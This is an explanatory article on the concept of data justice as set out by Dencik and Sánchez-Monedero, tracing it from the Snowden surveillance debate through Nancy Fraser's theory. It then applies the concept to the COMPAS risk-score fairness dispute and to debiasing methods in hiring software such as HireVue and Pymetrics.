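# Data justice as set out by Lina Dencik and Javier Sánchez-Monedero

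## What the 2022 essay says and where the concept came from

Data justice is an approach that judges data systems by their part in social and economic inequality. These systems range from databases of phone records to software that scores job applicants. Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero (2022) set out the concept in *Data justice*, a short essay published on 14 January 2022 in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, in a special section called "Concepts of the digital society". They argue that the effects of data systems on society are questions of social justice, and that digital rights such as privacy cover only some of the issues. They trace where the concept came from, compare how policymakers, computer scientists and campaigners have used it, and conclude that its meaning is unsettled.

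Lina Dencik, the first author, is a media scholar. When the essay appeared, she worked at Cardiff University, where she ran the Data Justice Lab with Arne Hintz, Joanna Redden and Emiliano Treré. By 2025 she was a professor at Goldsmiths, University of London. Javier Sánchez-Monedero came from computer science. His 2013 doctoral thesis at the University of Granada was on ordinal classification, the task of predicting categories that have a natural order, such as mild, moderate and severe. Cardiff University's *Javier Sanchez-Monedero* page lists publications on the thickness of melanomas, wind speed and the credit ratings of European states, among other subjects. In 2018 he joined Cardiff to work on DATAJUSTICE, a project that Dencik led with European Research Council funding. He had moved to the University of Córdoba by the time the essay appeared, and in a March 2024 talk, *Inteligencia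 artificial al servicio de tus jefes* (2024) ("Artificial intelligence at the service of your bosses"), he gave both Córdoba and the Data Justice Lab as his affiliations.

The essay is about datafication, the growing use of data collection and data-driven technology to run areas of social life. Much of that technology relies on machine-learning models, programs that use patterns found in past cases to predict the outcome of a new one. Social justice, an older and more contested idea, concerns how a society divides resources, respect and political voice among its members. In a 2018 post for the DATAJUSTICE project, Dencik, Jansen and Metcalfe follow the political theorist Iris Marion Young in extending this to the institutions and habits through which some groups dominate others. They also prefer to start from injustices that people report, and they chose to listen to low-paid workers, refugees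 and asylum seekers, and minorities whom the police target.

The essay takes its definition of data justice from *Exploring data justice* by Dencik, Hintz and colleagues (2019), the introduction to a journal issue that grew out of a conference in Cardiff. They wrote that scholars had used the term for an analysis of data that "pays particular attention to structural inequality", and so to the different ways data systems affect different groups. They were describing how others used the term, not prescribing what it must mean, and Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero are equally cautious in the essay.

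### The Snowden leaks and the privacy debate

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that the whistleblower Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were collecting data on ordinary people's communications in bulk. Some of the monitoring was more targeted. *Towards data justice* (Dencik, Hintz and Cable, 2016) describes a watchlist that included UNICEF, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and a GCHQ programme that tapped fibre-optic cables to log visitors to the WikiLeaks site.

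Public debate quickly became an argument between security and privacy. Since the attacks of September 2001, governments had justified surveillance by the threat of terrorism. The critics best equipped to reply were technologists and digital rights organisations, who had technical and legal means available to them. They promoted encrypted messaging and anonymous browsing, lobbied for tighter data protection, and took GCHQ to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which found some of the agency's activities unlawful. Dencik, Hintz and Cable call this a "techno-legal" response. They credit it with forcing governments to admit to secret practices, but each of these methods protects a person's communications from an intruder, so intrusion came to look like the whole problem.

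This left out, among other things, how people were sorted. The essay adopts the media scholar Mark Andrejevic's reading that the programmes served more to find patterns across populations and profile categories of people than to follow individuals. An analyst who knows how people of a certain type behave can draw conclusions about somebody who has disclosed almost nothing, so a person's own consent or secrecy alone does not determine what can be inferred about them.

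The privacy debate also tended to treat everyone as equally exposed. Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero call that an "all-too-comfortable narrative", because the burdens of datafication fall mostly on poor and marginalised groups. Targeted surveillance, for example, is usually aimed at minority communities and political activists, so replacing mass surveillance with it solves very little for them. Many digital rights advocates nonetheless regarded it as a benign alternative because it spares most people.

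### Eleven interviews with activists

The term entered the Cardiff group's work through an interview study. Dencik, Hintz and Cable wanted to know whether people who campaigned on other causes had taken up the fight against surveillance. Between March and June 2015 they interviewed 11 activists in Britain for about an hour each, eight in person and three over Skype. They excluded digital rights groups and the people who looked after each organisation's technology. They chose groups with a more or less adversarial relationship with the state, mostly through existing contacts. The sample included Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress, the Stop the War Coalition, the Muslim Council of Wales, the housing group ACORN and an anti-fracking activist.

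Many of these people had seen undercover police infiltrate their own group or knew someone who had. Snowden's documents therefore surprised few of them, although the scale of the surveillance did. The documents also changed little in what they did. Only Greenpeace overhauled its communications as a direct result; CAGE, which campaigns for victims of the "war on terror", made large changes after its interview. Most of the others did not routinely use encryption. Some said they lacked the skill or the money, and some felt that secrecy conflicted with being an open and lawful mass movement. They also needed Facebook and Twitter to reach supporters, and a few harvested data themselves. The ACORN activist described campaign software that collects people's social media profiles. Several were still careful about what they wrote online. The activist from the Muslim Council of Wales advised members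 that, before making any statement, they should consider how others might misconstrue it.

Few of the activists saw surveillance as their own cause. "I don't think it's for us to campaign on surveillance," one anti-fracking activist said, and others also left the subject to specialists. The researchers saw a "disconnect" between technology activism and social justice activism, and they proposed data justice as a way to close it. They used the term to mean the consequences of data-driven processes for social and economic claims. These include the repression of protest and the use of data to govern people in line with particular political and economic interests. An American consumer group had already taken the name Data Justice in 2015 to campaign on big data as a cause of economic inequality.

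Eleven interviews, arranged largely through the researchers' own contacts, cannot show how common these attitudes were. The researchers also acknowledge that groups with little time and money have to specialise, which would explain much of the disconnect even if nothing were wrong with the privacy debate. A bigger problem is the gap between the findings and the proposal. The interviews covered surveillance, the leaks and the activists' own behaviour online, but not what data systems do to the tenants, workers or Muslims for whom these groups campaign. The claim that sorting harms such people rests on the surveillance literature the researchers cite. The study is therefore decent evidence that the privacy campaign had not recruited these activists, but much weaker evidence that data justice would recruit them.

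### Older sources

Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero take the idea of sorting from Oscar Gandy's book *The Panoptic Sort*, published in 1993, twenty years before the leaks. Gandy's point, as they use it, is that information systems control people by dividing them into categories as well as by watching them. They also take a method from critical data studies, which is to examine data together with the power relations, ideology and social practices around it. The essay's key texts from that field date from 2012 to 2014.

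The concept takes its politics from media justice. Scholars and activists in this tradition ask whose voices the media carry and who owns the channels, and they want movements for communication rights to join with movements for economic rights. Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero apply this approach to data. They argue that discussion should begin with the people who are harmed, and that the right definition of a problem "may not actually be about data". This separates their approach from most proposals for better technology. Redden (2025), in *Data justice*, adds the related tradition of digital justice and traces an early framework for it to the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition, which campaigned for equitable access to media and common ownership. Redden also wrote a book with Dencik, Hintz and Treré, which Sage published in 2022 under the same title as the essay.

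### Nancy Fraser's three questions

Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero draw on the American philosopher Nancy Fraser to explain why people can agree that something is wrong with a data system and still talk past each other. In *Abnormal Justice* (2008), Fraser observes that arguments about justice normally rest on shared assumptions. Two parties may disagree over the size of a pension while agreeing that the subject is money, that the people concerned are fellow citizens and that the state should decide. In "abnormal" times they dispute those assumptions as well. In Fraser's example, unions in rich countries want to block imports produced below domestic labour and environmental standards, while organisations of workers in poorer countries call that protectionism. The two sides disagree about whose interests count and which body should decide. Such disputes centre on what justice is about, who is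 owed it, and how to settle disagreements on those two points.

The essay applies these questions to datafication in general, but they are easier to grasp in the case of mass surveillance. If surveillance is treated as a privacy problem, the wrong (the "what") is that an agency collected someone's communications without sufficient reason, and it ends when the collection ends. Treating it as a justice problem adds what the agency does with the records, whom it marks as a threat and what then happens to them. Fraser distinguishes injustice in resources, in the standing of groups and in political voice. The watchlist in the Snowden documents included Agha Saeed, a former political science professor who advocates for Muslim civil liberties, which raises a question of standing in Fraser's scheme. Members of a religious community who hesitate to speak about politics have lost some of their political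 voice.

Under privacy law, justice is owed to the individual whose data the agency took, usually through rights against his or her own state. This works badly across borders. Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Pakistan was also on the watchlist, and a debate among American voters about their own privacy does not help someone in that position. Fraser would give a claim to everyone subject to a governing structure, whether or not they are members. An account of justice must also count the groups that the sorting produces. Datafication makes this harder because, as Dencik and colleagues point out, people have little or no say over the categories algorithms put them in. They may not recognise the category either, which makes it hard to find the others in it and protest together.

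Privacy campaigners looked to courts, regulators and engineers to settle the matter. They work with the first two questions already answered. A tribunal, for example, can find that GCHQ exceeded its powers, but it is not the tribunal's job to decide whether those powers serve a just society. Fraser rejects leaving such questions to either powerful states or experts, and wants new global democratic institutions that are accountable to public debate. Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero want the people most affected to help define the problem, but they don't name a body in which that could happen.

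The two framings differ less in practice than in theory, because people can use privacy law to make claims about justice. In *'Rescuing' data justice*, Dencik (2025) acknowledges that people have used the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation in disputes over discrimination and democracy, but she objects that it still works through the rights of the individual data subject.

The essay describes data as "a matter in and of justice". This means, first, that people can make claims of justice about data systems because those systems help or harm them, even though theories of justice from Aristotle to John Rawls have concentrated on political institutions and personal morality and neglected information systems. Second, a data system embodies a view of what the problem is and what would count as solving it. Bulk collection, for instance, makes sense if analysts can find terrorist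 threats in the records of a whole population. Once an agency has built a system on that premise, people tend to argue about how much data it needs and under what safeguards, rather than about the premise. In this way, datafication can supply what the essay calls "its own justifications". This is the essay's boldest idea, and the authors support it more with other theorists' arguments than with cases.

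### A concept without a settled meaning

Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero spend much of the essay surveying rival approaches to data justice and offer no single theory. Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data governance, proposed a framework in 2017 that would protect both a person's right to appear in the data and the right to withdraw from it. Other writers want data trusts, in which an independent intermediary manages people's data for them, or data commons, which treat data as a public good. The essay also covers data ethics, statistical fairness, and campaigners who would abolish certain systems outright. These positions conflict. A data trust, for example, assumes that somebody should hold the data, while an abolitionist would say that nobody should hold a police database. Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero sympathize with the campaigners, but they do not argue for excluding the other approaches.

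Dencik and colleagues had already described a deeper split in 2019. On one view, if data collection is central to present-day capitalism and its inequalities, "data justice" is nearly a contradiction in terms and useful only for criticism. Others treat it as an ideal that can guide reform in particular places. The 2022 essay does not resolve the disagreement and concludes that the meaning of data justice is "still up for grabs".

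Those last words echo Fraser, who used them to describe a difficulty and then tried to resolve it. She proposed that social arrangements are just when they permit everyone to take part in social life as peers. She also warned that wider argument cannot overcome injustice by itself, because people need institutions able to grant redress and a fairly stable framework for judging claims. Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero adopt her questions but not her answers. This keeps the concept open to very different movements, but the questions, though good, don't provide a test of whether a particular system is just. Three years later Dencik still described the relationship between data and justice as "far from settled", although by then she argued more firmly for collective remedies and against individual and market ones. Redden writes that the lab does not see data justice as having "a predefined end goal".

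## The COMPAS risk score: data justice compared with data ethics and fairness in machine learning

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that scores criminal defendants in the United States on how likely they are to reoffend. Northpointe, now Equivant, developed the software. Each defendant gets a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Three years before their essay, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik used COMPAS as the main case in *How to (partially) evaluate automated decision systems* (2018), a working paper on auditing such software.

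Journalists at ProPublica, an American non-profit news organisation, started the dispute over COMPAS in May 2016. Through a public records request, they obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, where officials consulted COMPAS mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they matched scores to court records and counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The false positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend but were predicted to, was 44.85% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.45% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). White defendants who did reoffend were more likely to have had low scores (48%) than Black defendants who did (28%).

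Northpointe replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica's own tables largely support this, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. The rates are closer when defendants with the same score are compared. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, a reanalysis for the *Washington Post*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) found that 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

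The journalists made a mistake in processing their data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), it inflated the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive rates. The working paper mistakenly lists race among the variables that COMPAS uses, then reports Northpointe's statement that none of its 137 variables is race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also say that COMPAS does not use race. However, Black defendants are more likely to have prior arrests, which raise the score.

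### Why both standards cannot hold

The two sides were using different measures of fairness, and a tool can satisfy both only in special cases. The reason is the base rate, which is how common the predicted outcome is in a group. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people reoffend in the first and 300 in the second. Suppose also that the tool works equally well on both groups by Northpointe's standard, with 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffending, and that it flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group.

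| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

Group A has more wrongly flagged people and fewer non-reoffenders to divide them by. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

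false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. If v and c are the same for both groups and p differs, the false positive rates must differ.

Changing c could equalise the false positive rates, but to bring group A's rate down to 17% while keeping v at 60%, the tool would have to catch only about 26% of that group's reoffenders. Chouldechova did the same calculation with the Broward County data, where the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. COMPAS would have had to miss around 70% of Black reoffenders, instead of 28%. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

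The working paper misstates this result, citing Corbett-Davies and colleagues for the claim that both notions of fairness are "mathematically guaranteed within the same scenario". Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed that Northpointe's kind of fairness guarantees the imbalance ProPublica found. If the same share of each group reoffends within each risk category, a group with a higher overall reoffending rate must have a larger share of its members in the higher category. Some of those members will not reoffend, so COMPAS flags a larger share of the group's non-reoffenders. A year later, the slides for Sánchez-Monedero (2019), *Learning to audit data-driven sociotechnical systems*, repeat the mistake by calling the two definitions "mathematically compatible". The slide's heading, "Compatible claims", is right, because ProPublica and Northpointe were both reporting true facts about COMPAS.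 The mistake is surprising from a machine-learning specialist, but it does little damage to the working paper, which concludes anyway that a general statistical definition of fairness may be impossible.

### Arrests and crimes

So far "reoffend" has meant "get arrested again". Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik point out that COMPAS therefore predicts both that a person will commit another crime and that the police will catch them. Many offenders are never caught. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

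This matters for fairness if police catch some groups more often than others. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews the evidence, which varies by offence. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence does not point to policing as a major cause of the difference in arrests.

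Fogliato and colleagues then tested a common defence of COMPAS, that the gap in error rates is a harmless by-product of different reoffending rates. They supposed that white defendants in Broward County had reoffended as often as Black defendants, but that the police had missed the extra offenders. If the defence were right, the gaps in error rates should have closed. Instead, they widened under most assumptions about which people the police had missed. For example, if the missed offenders mostly had low scores, COMPAS had underrated even more white reoffenders than ProPublica counted. The exercise assumes that arrest records for Black defendants are accurate, and it cannot show how many offenders the police missed. But it shows that a tool can look fair as a predictor of arrest and still be unfair as a predictor of crime.

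The working paper turns this into questions for auditors, starting from a textbook definition that a program learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. An auditor should ask how the task, the experience and the performance have been turned into numbers. This means asking what the input variables are and how they are produced, what the model predicts, and what the learning algorithm optimises and whether that is the problem the system is supposed to solve. The 2019 slides add the question of whether the software does better than the human process it would replace.

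The question about optimisation is the most fundamental. A learning algorithm is set to minimise or maximise a quantity called its objective function, which is usually some measure of error against past records. If the records are arrests, a model that reproduces the habits of the police will score well, and making it more accurate will only make it reproduce them more closely. The working paper illustrates this with a study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a program that directs police patrols, on drug arrests in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to two areas with largely non-white and poor populations, although the researchers estimated that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

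### What data ethics would ask of COMPAS

In *What is data ethics?* (2016), the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo define data ethics as a branch of ethics concerned with data, algorithms and the practices around them, which aims to support good conduct and good values. In slides for the University of Oxford (2018), Taddeo lists more specific concerns: transparency, accountability, ethical auditing, professional codes, consent and privacy.

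Some of these principles would have helped in Broward County. Northpointe refused to disclose how its algorithm worked, so outsiders could not fully assess it. A transparency rule would have changed that. Accountability would have required somebody to answer for a wrong score. Consent fits the case badly, because most defendants answered the COMPAS questionnaire when they were booked into jail, where they could hardly choose freely.

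Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero report the criticism that data ethics treats such problems only as matters for individual moral judgement or for procedural safeguards that leave existing power unchallenged. Northpointe could publish its model and appoint an ethics board while the county went on jailing the same people. Dencik went further in 2025, arguing that technology companies have used ethics to look responsive while avoiding regulation, a practice critics call "ethics-washing", and that they have removed ethics teams that got in the way of business.

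That is a fair description of much corporate ethics, but it is less fair to the philosophers. In *What is data ethics?*, Floridi and Taddeo call for a "macroethics" and explicitly reject narrow, ad hoc approaches. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* likewise warns against confusing a company's use of ethics with ethics itself. A philosopher could conclude on ethical grounds that a county should not use COMPAS. Still, Floridi and Taddeo describe the goal as maximising the value of data science for society, which assumes there is value to maximise, and a defendant might want to question that assumption first.

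Linnet Taylor's framework connects the two approaches. *What is data justice?* (2017) uses the language of data ethics in looking for "ethical paths through a datafying world", but builds those paths from things people can claim as rights. The framework's three pillars are visibility, engagement with technology, and antidiscrimination. The first two cover both taking part and staying out, so Taylor pairs a right to appear in data with a right to withdraw from it.

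Applied to COMPAS, visibility covers how a person from a heavily policed neighbourhood has more on file than someone elsewhere who behaves the same way. Engagement concerns whether a defendant can decline the questionnaire without being disadvantaged. Antidiscrimination covers both the error rates and the ability to challenge them. The pillars thus capture more of the case than a list of good practices does, but they are weaker on refusal. A defendant who opts out still has an arrest record and still needs a decision on bail, so the right to withdraw is of little use unless the court has another acceptable way of deciding.

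### What fairness research would ask

Researchers in machine-learning fairness define fairness as measurable properties of a model and build methods to achieve them. COMPAS raised the question for them of which error rates to equalise. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) explains that the rival standards express different theories of fairness. Under Northpointe's theory, a score should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it, while under ProPublica's theory, the groups should have comparable error rates.

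Both sides have decent arguments. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think a rule is hard to call equitable if a score of seven corresponds to different risks for Black and white defendants, and deliberately giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants would violate equal treatment. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness altogether. Chouldechova points out that if a flag leads to a harsher penalty, the average extra penalty for non-reoffenders in one group compared with the other is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the penalty a flag adds. With ProPublica's figures, and supposing that a flag added a year in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend about eleven weeks longer in jail on average than white defendants who did not reoffend. Longer criminal records don't fully explain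 the difference in false positive rates, because Chouldechova still found that the odds of a false flag were 1.72 times higher for Black defendants after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. Chouldechova suggests that in some cases it may be better to give up Northpointe's standard, for example by setting different cut-offs for each group.

After ten more years of work, researchers have still not settled on one fairness criterion. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair. As long as the data of two groups differ at all, a model can pass every test on the list and fail another. This strong result rests on a demanding idea of fairness, under which any difference between the groups' data counts as a potential violation, even though many such differences may not matter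 to anybody. They also show that approximate fairness is possible, and calculate how much predictive power a model must lose to achieve it.

### The essay's objections

Data justice starts with what the system is for, who set its goal and who may refuse it. Purpose matters because it affects what an error does to people. Chouldechova mentions the PCRA, a risk score in the US federal courts that is meant to guide efforts to reduce reoffending, so a high score may bring help. A false positive there gives someone support they did not need, while one in Broward County could keep someone in jail, even if the error rates were identical.

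Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero first object that people treat bias as if it were the whole of discrimination. They rely partly on *Beyond Debiasing*, a 2021 report by Balayn and Gürses for the network European Digital Rights. Balayn and Gürses found that the EU's policy documents on AI favoured debiasing datasets (changing the data to reduce measured differences between groups) and wrongly suggested that systems trained on the result would not discriminate. COMPAS supports the objection. Even if Northpointe had equalised every error rate, the county would still have been detaining people because of what others with similar records had done, and people in neighbourhoods with more police would still have had longer records.

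The essay goes further and describes bias as a structural feature of data systems that grows out of a history of sorting people. COMPAS alone cannot establish such a general claim. It does show that bias can come from institutions outside the software, so debiasing the software is insufficient, though not necessarily useless.

Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero also question whether technologists are legitimate arbiters of justice, a doubt they take from Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Jędrzej Niklas. Balayn and Gürses argue that if the law requires debiasing, the company providing the system gets to decide what counts as discrimination and when it has done enough. This is a good argument against leaving the choice of fairness standard to Northpointe, which defended COMPAS by a standard that COMPAS met. It works less well against academic researchers such as Chouldechova, who writes that fairness is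 "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) uses COMPAS to teach students that technical researchers may be unable to solve such problems with technical tools alone. If anything, the impossibility results support the essay's case, because they prove that the choice between standards cannot be settled by mathematics and somebody has to make a political decision.

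The best objection concerns goals. Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero want computer scientists to focus less on a system's inputs and outputs and more on how what it optimises relates to the real task. A judge deciding whether to release someone wants to know whether that person is dangerous or will fail to return to court. The main COMPAS score instead predicts a new arrest for any misdemeanour or felony within two years, and no choice of error rates removes that mismatch. A separate score covers violence, but ProPublica found that its predictions of violent reoffending were right only 20% of the time.

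Most of this comes from within computer science, though. The essay cites two machine-learning researchers, Sara Hooker and Zachary Lipton, for the argument about optimisation. It cites the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and colleagues for the point that claims of fairness depend on the values embedded in a system. Friedler also wrote, with the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and others, one of the papers the essay cites for treating software as part of a social system. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had raised the problem of rearrest in 2016, and they suggested that courts might replace bail requirements with electronic monitoring so that nobody goes to jail unnecessarily. So the line between data justice and fairness research is less clear than the essay's summary of the field suggests. Data justice adds the demand that the people whom the system scores should have a say in its goal, and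 that they may reject it. An engineer can correct a badly chosen target without consulting them, and even a tool that predicted crime perfectly could serve a policy they had good reason to oppose.

### The case for measurement

The field's best reply is that measurement exposes injustice and gives people evidence to challenge it. Without ProPublica's count of false positives there would have been no COMPAS controversy, and statisticians worked out how far arrest records might mislead. A judge's hunches leave no comparable record to examine. Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement, and argues against abandoning these tools "on the basis of negative headlines". Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that human decision-makers face the same conflict between standards and have further biases.

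The working paper cites Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who found in 2018 that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did, as did a simple formula with two variables. Those people's predictions also had unequal false positive rates, even when they did not know a defendant's race. These findings weaken the case for buying COMPAS, but they also make it less likely that removing the software would remove the disparity.

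More recent work makes a more modest reply. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) separates the risk score from the decision. Using the ProPublica data, it works out how the best rule for releasing people changes with the weight a decision-maker gives to each kind of error and with the fairness requirement imposed. This exposes a value judgement that a single cut-off would hide, so a defendant's lawyer or a voter can dispute it. Smola and Smola similarly quantify the trade-off involved in approximate fairness. Neither work gives a reason to think that the decision-maker's goals are the right ones. Huq (2019), a law professor, proposes measuring a criminal justice algorithm's long-term effects on racial stratification, which is closer to the concerns of data justice. Those effects would be much harder to estimate than an error rate, but they are an empirical question, and critics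 of the software would need an answer as much as its defenders.

Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero do not object to measurement itself, and their working paper recommends open-source tools for detecting bias. Balayn and Gürses call for independent bias audits, provided that auditors also assess the system's objectives. They also say officials should not collect more data on minorities in the name of debiasing, a caution relevant to any group already under heavy surveillance.

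The harder problem is getting courts to act on an audit. Neither ProPublica nor the defendants whose scores it analysed had power over the courts. Within months of the investigation, the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy in a ruling on COMPAS but allowed judges to keep using it in sentencing.

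## Hiring software and a border lie detector: what technical training added to the critique of debiasing

Some makers of hiring software sell their products as a remedy for bias, whereas Northpointe had to defend COMPAS against a charge of it. That makes the hiring products a good test of the essay's doubts about debiasing. In *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2020), Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards examined three that British employers were using: HireVue and Pymetrics, which are American, and Applied, which is British.

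The researchers worked from patents, company papers, recorded seminars and some open-source code from Pymetrics. They had no access to trained models or clients' data, and did not examine whether the products pick good employees. Their study can therefore identify faults in a design, but not how often any of the products discriminates. These companies were also unusually open. The researchers left out other British systems because their makers either did not claim to reduce bias or published too little to analyse.

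### How the products look for bias

Pymetrics has applicants play games and scores their traits from how they play. For software developers, the desirable traits include learning and a willingness to delay gratification. A model trained on the results of a role's top performers then scores how well the applicant fits the role. Pymetrics compares these scores by age, gender and ethnicity. It reports in its patent that some games gave different scores by age and gender, but that it found no statistically significant difference in the final score. That is reassuring but doesn't prove that the groups score equally, since a test on a small sample can miss a real difference.

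Pymetrics also published a tool that checks hiring results against the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that the lowest group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply, and 160 men and 50 women pass. The selection rates are 40% for men and 25% for women. The women's rate is only 62.5% of the men's, so the process fails. At least 64 women would have had to pass to meet the rule.

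The paper's own example contains a mistake. It takes 1,000 successful candidates from three groups, numbering 350, 320 and 330, and divides 320 by 350 to get 0.91, a comfortable pass. But these are counts, not selection rates, so the calculation is right only if equal numbers applied from each group. If 500 people had applied from the first group and 1,000 from the second, the selection rates would be 70% and 32%, and the ratio about 0.46.

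HireVue scored recorded video interviews as well as games, using both what applicants said and how they said it. It compared applicants with people already doing the job. Its simpler method of debiasing is to remove the inputs that make a model break the four-fifths rule, then retrain the model and test it again until it passes. HireVue gives slow speech as an example of such an input, since it might be typical of the best technical support staff but also more common among men.

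The other method changes the objective function, which ordinarily adds up the errors for everyone, so that the largest group counts most. In a patent document published in 2017, HireVue proposes to calculate each group's error separately, adjust it for the size of the group, and add the results:

E(corrected) = E(A) + E(B) + E(C) + …

Suppose the training data contain 900 men and 100 women. One model has an average error of 0.10 for men and 0.40 for women, while another has 0.15 for both. The first model has the lower average error across all 1,000 people, at 0.13 against 0.15. HireVue's formula adds the two groups' averages, so it favors the second model, at 0.30 against 0.50. This gives the groups equal weight but does not require equal errors. A model with errors of 0.05 for men and 0.24 for women would beat both under the formula, with a total of 0.29.

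HireVue then adds a penalty:

E(with penalty) = E(corrected) + P

P is zero if the model's selections satisfy the four-fifths rule, and otherwise a penalty that the user chooses. The algorithm now has to optimize for both accuracy for each group and similar selection rates, which can conflict for much the same reason as in the COMPAS dispute. If an employer's records rate 50% of men and 30% of women as good performers, a model that reproduced the records perfectly would have a selection ratio of 0.6, which is below four-fifths, and incur the penalty.

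Applied leaves the scoring to people. It checks job adverts for gendered language and hides information that could reveal an applicant's group. It also advises employers to split applications into separate answers, shuffle them and have several people mark each one. Charts then show at which stage a group drops out.

### Objections to these methods

The software from HireVue and Pymetrics learns what a good employee is from employees the hiring company already rates highly. If managers have favoured a certain kind of person, the model will score similar applicants highly. The two vendors can adjust how many people pass from each group, but the definition of talent stays the same. In *Interrogating sociotechnical systems for interdisciplinary research*, slides for a talk at Durham, Sánchez-Monedero (2021) wrote that "predict talent" becomes "compare the scores with current employees". Arrest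 records pose the same problem, since a model trained on them also learns from the judgements of the institution that uses it.

Data on current employees also leave out the people the company wrongly rejected. A model that passes 40% of men and 40% of women fully satisfies the four-fifths rule, even if most of the women it rejects would have done the job well and most of the men it rejects would not. ProPublica could count wrongly flagged defendants because court records showed what they did next, but an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

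Combined traits are another gap. Pymetrics compared ethnic groups with one another, and men with women, but not, for example, Hispanic women with white men. An invented case shows what this can hide. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, with these selection rates:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Black | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| All | 40% | 40% | 40% |

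The ratio is a perfect 1.0 by sex alone and by race alone, but it is 0.6 between white men and either white women or Black men. The authors also found no sign that the companies had tested for bias by disability or social class.

One could add a penalty for every combination of traits, and a specialist's knowledge helps most in assessing this option. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues point out that each new term dilutes the influence of the others, and that the algorithm may then fail to settle on a useful model. They do not mention that HireVue's penalty is also all-or-nothing. A ratio of 0.79 draws the same penalty as one of 0.30, so the penalty gives no guidance to an algorithm that improves a model in small steps. HireVue published no test results for the method, so these are criticisms of the method as proposed.

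The last objection is that the four-fifths rule comes from US guidelines and has no equivalent in British law. Under the Equality Act 2010, a tribunal may compare the proportions of each group that a practice puts at a disadvantage, but no fixed ratio decides the case. The employer can also defend the practice as a "proportionate" means to a "legitimate" aim. A practice with a ratio of 0.85 could therefore be unlawful in Britain, and one with a ratio of 0.625 could be lawful. The authors doubt that anyone could program such a judgement. If an American product passes the four-fifths test, that is little evidence that a British employer can lawfully use it.

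These objections are good reasons not to accept a vendor's claim to have "solved" discrimination, but weaker reasons to prefer the old way of hiring. The authors cite evidence that discrimination against ethnic minority applicants in Britain has barely changed since the 1960s, and they had no data for comparing the software with the managers it replaces. Their main objection, to learning from past employees, also doesn't cover Applied, which does not score candidates automatically. Applied tries to debias a human procedure rather than a prediction, and the study's findings on that approach are fairly favourable.

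### What has changed since

HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis from its assessments, and the hiring company Harver bought Pymetrics in 2022. The law has changed more. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues had argued that data protection might help applicants more than equality law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Consent is one exception, but someone who needs a job is hardly free to refuse it. They concluded that fully automated hiring was plausibly illegal in the EU, but worried that an employer could escape the rule by having a manager rubber-stamp the result.

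Britain has since relaxed the restriction. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), employers have been able to use automated decisions since 5 February 2026 if they provide safeguards and a right to challenge the outcome. Stricter rules still apply to special category data, which includes ethnicity and health (Technology's Legal Edge, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment*, 2026).

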